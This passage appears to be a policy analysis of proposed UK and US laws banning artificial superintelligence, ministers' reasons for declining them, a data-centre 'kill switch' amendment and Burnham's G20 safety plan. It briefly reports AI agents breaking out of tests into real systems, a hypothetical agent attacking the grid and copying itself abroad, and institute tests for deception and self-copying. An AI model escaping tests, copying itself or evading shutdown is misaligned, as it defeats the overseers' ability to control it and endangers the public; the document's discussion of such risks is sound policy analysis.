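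The company could avoid the ban by moving five jobs to Texas. If the staff had already left, the UK might struggle to get them back, because its extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Without a similar American law, the ban would mainly affect people who stayed in Britain.

### What a ban in one country could achieve

There seems to be no published figure for how much of the most advanced AI training takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company can train models elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are American.

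It is also uncertain whether companies would leave. Computing power is easy to move, because engineers can rent it remotely in another country. Staff are harder to move, though the threat of a life sentence would give them a strong reason to go. Some firms with no interest in superintelligence might leave too, such as security companies that train models to test their clients' defences.

If little frontier training takes place in Britain, the ban would impose little burden but also prevent little. The Cabinet Office made a similar point about "kill switch" amendments that members of the House of Lords had proposed to a cyber security bill. According to Mondaq, it told the BBC that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The draft also does not define "operating", so it is unclear whether a British bank that used a superintelligent system in Texas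 over the internet would be operating it.

Mynet quotes Miotti as saying that a national law does not solve the problem of development elsewhere and that only agreements between countries can. In his article for PoliticsHome, Sobel calls superintelligence an international security problem that demands an international solution. Both want the ban to support treaty talks, because they think Britain could more credibly ask other countries to give up superintelligence after doing so itself.

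Parliament has usually banned weapons after countries negotiated treaties on them. Its Acts on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions could therefore use definitions that many governments had already accepted. Under ControlAI's draft, Britain would write the definition first and then try to persuade other countries to adopt it.

Belgium is a good precedent for ControlAI's approach. It banned landmines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, before there was a treaty on either, and most countries later joined the landmine treaty. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A landmine treaty can save many lives without them, whereas superintelligence developed anywhere would, according to Miotti, threaten every country. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the leading AI powers would therefore miss its main purpose.

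Negotiators could not assume that everyone used "superintelligence" to mean the same thing. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, and he had told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

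### The American bill

An American ban would reach much further, because so many of the leading developers are in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That was 15 days after Sobel's speech, so the timing supports his claim to have been first among G7 parliaments.

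The definition became narrower between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A system also qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Proving that it could would be at least as hard as proving that it met Sobel's definition.

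| | ControlAI's UK draft | US bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors | Bans work to improve listed skills or automate AI research | Bans systems with any one of six characteristics |
| Other advanced AI | No general pause | Pause until a new federal department sets safety rules, then approval before deployment |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Most severe penalty for a company | Fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus forfeiture | "Corporate death penalty" |

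The sponsors compare the bill's 20-year maximum penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some people who work on advanced AI support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

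The main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Writing in Reason, Del Schlangen points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say in their own press release that AI models can already do both.

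A press release is weak evidence of what a particular model can do, but the July attack on Hugging Face gives the hacking claim some support. The sponsors may also have meant to cover current systems, since Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI. Schlangen's criticism is therefore stronger as a warning about the bill's downsides than as a claim that its sponsors made a mistake.

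ControlAI's UK draft is narrower here than the American bill, which would bar a company from possessing a model able to automate AI research. ControlAI's draft would let the company keep that model and use it for research, provided that a person approved each stage. But both proposals would punish recklessness as well as intent.

The UK draft is also clearer than Casar's bill about automated research. Casar told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the phrase once and never defines it. Clause 6 of the UK draft lists the kinds of research it covers and explains when an AI system is acting autonomously.

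The American bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Common Dreams reported that the two wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both houses in the November elections. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends. In an interview released on 11 November, after the elections, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress covering only recursive self-improvement, and said it might win some Republican support.

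## Why ministers declined and what an unsupported bill can change

On the day of Sobel's speech, the British government said his bill was not the "right approach", but Figueiredo reported that it was exploring more limited measures against national security risks. The government did not fully explain its refusal, so most of its reasoning has to be inferred from what ministers told Parliament about AI law in the months before and after.

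### From a promised law to a possible one

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It did not promise to ban any kind of AI, so ministers could turn down Sobel's bill without breaking a manifesto promise. But they have not introduced a bill to regulate those companies either.

In November 2025 a minister said in the Lords that they could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The government's programme for the new session, announced in May 2026, did not include one. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not mention a bill in his reply but said the government had delivered 75 per cent of its plan for making the most of AI, according to Westminster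 Brief.

By July the government's position was "we will legislate where we need to", according to a minister quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", but its purpose was to make regulation help the economy.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that month and gave Narayan a place in the Cabinet. On 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, Narayan told MPs about the summer's incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and entered real systems (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He listed the government's responses, which included £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but did not include an AI bill.

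Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A little over two years after promising to pass a law, the government was now only willing to consider one.

### The reasons ministers gave

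Ministers' main argument is that Britain should regulate AI at the point of use. The financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending software, for example, and the medicines regulator with a tool that diagnoses cancer. In January 2026 Lord Leong, a government whip, said this fitted the rules to the risks in each sector and avoided a "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

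Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers, challenged him on this in the Lords on 3 February. She argued that Britain already regulates medical research and weapons manufacturing, and that independent experts should likewise test AI before and after its release (Hansard, 2026). She added that leading AI companies had repeatedly broken their own safety pledges.

The summer's incidents strengthened her case. According to Narayan's statement, they all arose in testing or development, before any bank or hospital was using the systems, so a rule that applies only at the point of use would have come too late. Narayan answered that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If so, that is a good argument for making those measures compulsory, since the organisations involved had not taken them all voluntarily, but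 a weaker argument for a ban.

Ministers also rely on the AI Security Institute. Leong said in February that the institute had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, checking for dangers such as deception and a model's ability to copy itself. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May that the institute's checks had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that the law already made many of those images illegal. In July a peer objected that the institute cannot compel companies to cooperate. Over the summer, one of the incidents turned out to be the institute's own, and it had to halt the relevant work and tighten its security.

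Economic growth is another reason ministers declined. Leong said any law must not stifle innovation or make the UK less competitive. Lord Holmes, whose own AI bills had failed, argued in July that dealing with AI sector by sector leaves investors and inventors without clear or consistent rules, and that an AI bill would help them. His argument supports a general law but does little for Sobel's bill, which would ban a line of research, so Sobel's supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the economic cost.

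Ministers were also unsure about superintelligence. Leong told Berger there was "considerable debate" about it, and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was expected within the next couple of years, which overstated what he had said. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, then said most experts expected AI to match people in general ability between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Campaigners answer that uncertainty is a reason to act early, because a ban would be useless once the technology existed.

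This last reason has become much weaker since the speech. When a radio interviewer asked Narayan on 2 December about the possibility of human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it" (LBC, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). But he added that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building AI at home, "shaped by our values". So someone can take the danger as seriously as Sobel does and still oppose his remedy.

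### What commentators inferred

Commentators have suggested other explanations. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. Both explanations are plausible and fit the vague answers ministers gave over the summer, but neither comes from a minister.

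Dependence on foreign models may also have made ministers cautious. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She uses the figures to argue against new regulation, but does not claim they explain why ministers declined to support Sobel's bill. A government that wanted British firms to get new models quickly would still have reason to worry about a law that threatened the models' developers with life imprisonment.

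### Publicity, an answer and a coalition

Sobel's bill got plenty of publicity, but there is no good evidence that the coverage changed anyone's mind. A peer had claimed in July that nine in ten people in Britain wanted mandatory standards for AI. If that is right, most of the public favoured regulation before they could have heard of the bill.

Until September, ministers could discuss AI law in general terms, but Sobel's motion made them say whether they would support a ban. His supporters can now ask them what the right approach would be, and hold them to their statement that they were looking at narrower measures. The gain is modest, because the government refused in one line and gave campaigners few arguments to rebut.

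The clearest result was a cross-party coalition. On 11 September, three days after the speech, ControlAI published the letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of the Labour left, the Conservative Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, all signed, as did Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians.

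The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" behind it. That request was much easier to grant, because Burnham could put AI on the agenda of a summit he was already going to host without finding time in Parliament or creating a criminal offence.

Some of the coalition existed before the bill. McDonnell, for example, had backed Sobel's "kill switch" amendment in the spring, when it had the support of 11 MPs. The later figure of more than 70 supporters is not directly comparable, because it includes peers and because signing a letter takes less commitment than putting a name to a detailed legal text.

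### Committees and the Lake debate

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The report appeared six days after Sobel's speech, but the inquiry was already under way by 25 February, when Narayan gave evidence to it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

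The committee wanted a comprehensive bill, which would deal with harms that AI can do now, such as discrimination, and would need a regulator with a very wide remit, whereas Sobel's bill is about a technology that does not exist yet. Ministers could accept either proposal and reject the other. The committee had one procedural advantage over Sobel, because the government normally answers a committee's report in writing within two months.

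Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli, found another way to get a fuller discussion, through the Backbench Business Committee, which can give time to the subject of a private member's bill but not to the bill itself. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced a debate for the evening of 26 October. It apparently moved, because Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Lake led it on Thursday 19 November.

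*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems, and British leadership on an agreement through the G20. These requests closely resemble the campaign's, but he did not need Sobel's bill to make them.

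A backbench debate suits this purpose better than a Ten Minute Rule speech in that several MPs can speak and a minister normally has to respond at the end. But a debate cannot change the law, even if everyone in the chamber agrees.

### The kill switch amendment

An amendment to a government bill can change the law, and this was the campaign's main alternative to a bill of its own. Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order a UK data centre to shut down, or to switch off a particular AI system, in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security.

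Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how the kill switch would work. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as it could, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. After a shutdown, an operator would have to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before reopening.

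Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre in Slough starts attacking the electricity grid. The minister could order the operator to switch the agent off. If the operator could not isolate the agent, the minister could order the whole site to close, which might also cut a hospital off from records it stored there. If the agent was running in Texas, or had already copied itself abroad, the order would achieve much less.

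Sobel's backers included the Labour MP Dawn Butler and the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne, who also sat on the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Ministers did not endorse the amendment.

In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own kill switch, which he called a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Some in the technology industry welcomed the aim but thought it incomplete. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

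Sobel's amendment is meant to deal with an attack launched from a British data centre. The government's objection is fair against the broader claim that a kill switch would stop all dangerous AI, but in an attack of this kind it would help to have the legal power, the equipment and some practice beforehand. The harder problem is deciding when to use the kill switch, since an order given too early could do more damage than the AI system.

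An amendment like this avoids the Friday objections and closure votes, because the government provides the time to debate its own bill. Ministers also want the rest of the bill to become law, so they cannot let it run out of time. The Lords is a particularly good place to try, because peers, unlike MPs, can debate any amendment that is in order. If peers vote for an amendment that ministers oppose, MPs have to consider it, although a government with a majority can usually remove it.

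The disadvantage is that an amendment has to fall within the bill's scope. A kill switch for data centres does, because the cyber bill already covers large data centres, starting with those that supply at least one megawatt of power to their computers. A criminal ban on developing superintelligence probably would not, so Sobel could use the cyber bill for emergency powers but needed a separate bill for the ban.

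By late October the cyber bill had reached its last main stage for amendments, which Smith expected on 26 October. It is unconfirmed whether peers voted on the kill switch or the bill has since become law.

### The clause ministers wrote themselves

The government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill on 19 October. According to Smith, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests and punish those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the rules as a critical supplier.

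Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure, intended to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in regulations, after ministers had consulted the industry. Both accounts can be right, because a broad power may lead to narrow rules. Smith was criticising the clause, so she had reason to emphasise its potential reach.

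Compulsory inspection and testing are also in ControlAI's draft. The sequence of events only weakly supports the idea that Sobel's bill produced the government's clause. The clause came less than six weeks after ministers had said they were exploring narrower measures, but they were already exploring them on the day Sobel spoke. In his statement the day before, Narayan had said he would consider stronger protections for autonomous AI in the cyber security rules, and he gave the summer's incidents as the reason.

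Others also pressed for changes to the same bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists three amendments from the crossbencher Lord Tarassenko on giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and one from Lord Birt to create a single cyber regulator, which the government rejected. Tarassenko's proposals are at least as close to the government's clause as Sobel's bill. Sobel's bill may have added to the pressure on ministers, but the incidents would probably have led to something similar without it.

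### Two bills that did lead to a change

Ten Minute Rule bills on other subjects have sometimes led to a law by another route. In June 2011 the Labour MP Alex Cunningham proposed to ban smoking in cars carrying children. The House gave him leave by 78 votes to 66, but his bill went no further. The government preferred to persuade parents through publicity campaigns. Lord Ribeiro, a Conservative peer and surgeon, introduced a similar bill in the Lords the following year.

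In January 2014, peers voted to add the measure to the government's Children and Families Bill. Ministers then allowed their MPs a free vote, and the Commons supported it by 376 to 107. The ban took effect in England in October 2015, more than four years after Cunningham's speech.

Cunningham can take credit for putting the proposal to MPs early and showing that it could win a vote. But the amendment in the Lords changed the law, and Ribeiro and several health charities had also campaigned for it, so the measure might well have passed in 2014 even if Cunningham had never spoken.

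Holly Lynch, the Labour MP for Halifax, has a stronger claim. In February 2017 she used the Ten Minute Rule to propose tougher sentences for people who assault emergency workers. Her bill fell at that year's general election. Chris Bryant, another Labour MP, then came first in the ballot, asked the public to choose his subject from a shortlist and took up the same cause with her help. His bill had ministers' support and became the Assaults on Emergency Workers (Offences) Act 2018 about a year and a half after her speech.

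Both proposals were short and easy to explain, and ministers could accept them without setting up a new system of regulation. They were also chosen as examples because they succeeded. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the hundreds of failed Ten Minute Rule bills had a later effect, so these two cases show that this can happen but not how often.

The smoking ban is the closer parallel for Sobel, since it became law through an amendment that ministers had not wanted. A kill switch requirement could become law the same way if peers insisted on it. The ban on superintelligence would need a government bill with a wide enough scope, or an MP willing to use a place in the private members' bill ballot for it.

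### Burnham's change of approach

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to do significant harm. He wanted the G20 to reach an agreement on AI safety, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the "Manchester Compact". It would have four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
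- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He had gone a long way towards meeting the September letter's second request, for an agreement through the G20, but had not moved towards the first. None of the four aims would prohibit superintelligence, and a company could meet the first three while trying to build it.

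Burnham explained the urgency by reading the committee a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken the attack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

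Byrne says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, had also set out many of the principles that the Prime Minister adopted.

These explanations do not rule out some influence from the campaign. Davies reported before the Lake debate that Burnham had already called the UK "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation, so the attack and the institute's letter, which both came later, cannot be the full explanation. Sobel and the 70 or so signatories had been asking for a G20 agreement since September. They may have helped bring the idea to Burnham's attention, but Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency and would have needed an agenda anyway.

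Burnham's warning about AI that could build itself without human control also resembles the draft's rule against automating AI research, but this warning more likely came from the institute, whose letter discussed that danger.

### Signs that the bill has had an effect

Timing alone is poor evidence because so much else happened in the same three months. Developments that would be hard to explain without the bill would be more useful evidence.

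| Sign | Why it would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A minister cites the bill or the September letter as a reason for a new measure | It would be direct evidence of influence | Burnham cited the AI Security Institute's letter and the cyber attack |
| A government text uses one of the draft's unusual ideas, such as defining superintelligence by its ability to overcome the state | Ministers would be unlikely to arrive at it independently | The October clause covers inspection and testing, which others had also proposed |
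| The G20 discusses a prohibition | A ban is the campaign's distinctive demand | Burnham's four aims do not include one |
| A ballot winner adopts the bill | It would have a real chance of a debate on a Friday | The next draw is at the start of the next session |

A minister's acknowledgement would be weaker evidence of the bill's influence than shared wording, since governments like to thank backbenchers for work they had already decided to do. If ministers published a bill that required a person to approve each stage of automated AI research, ControlAI's draft would be an obvious place to look for its origin.

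More signatures would show that the campaign was growing, but 100 signatures on a letter would not change the law unless some came from ministers or from MPs prepared to vote on a Friday. A new date for the second reading would mean even less, because Sobel can name one without the government's agreement.
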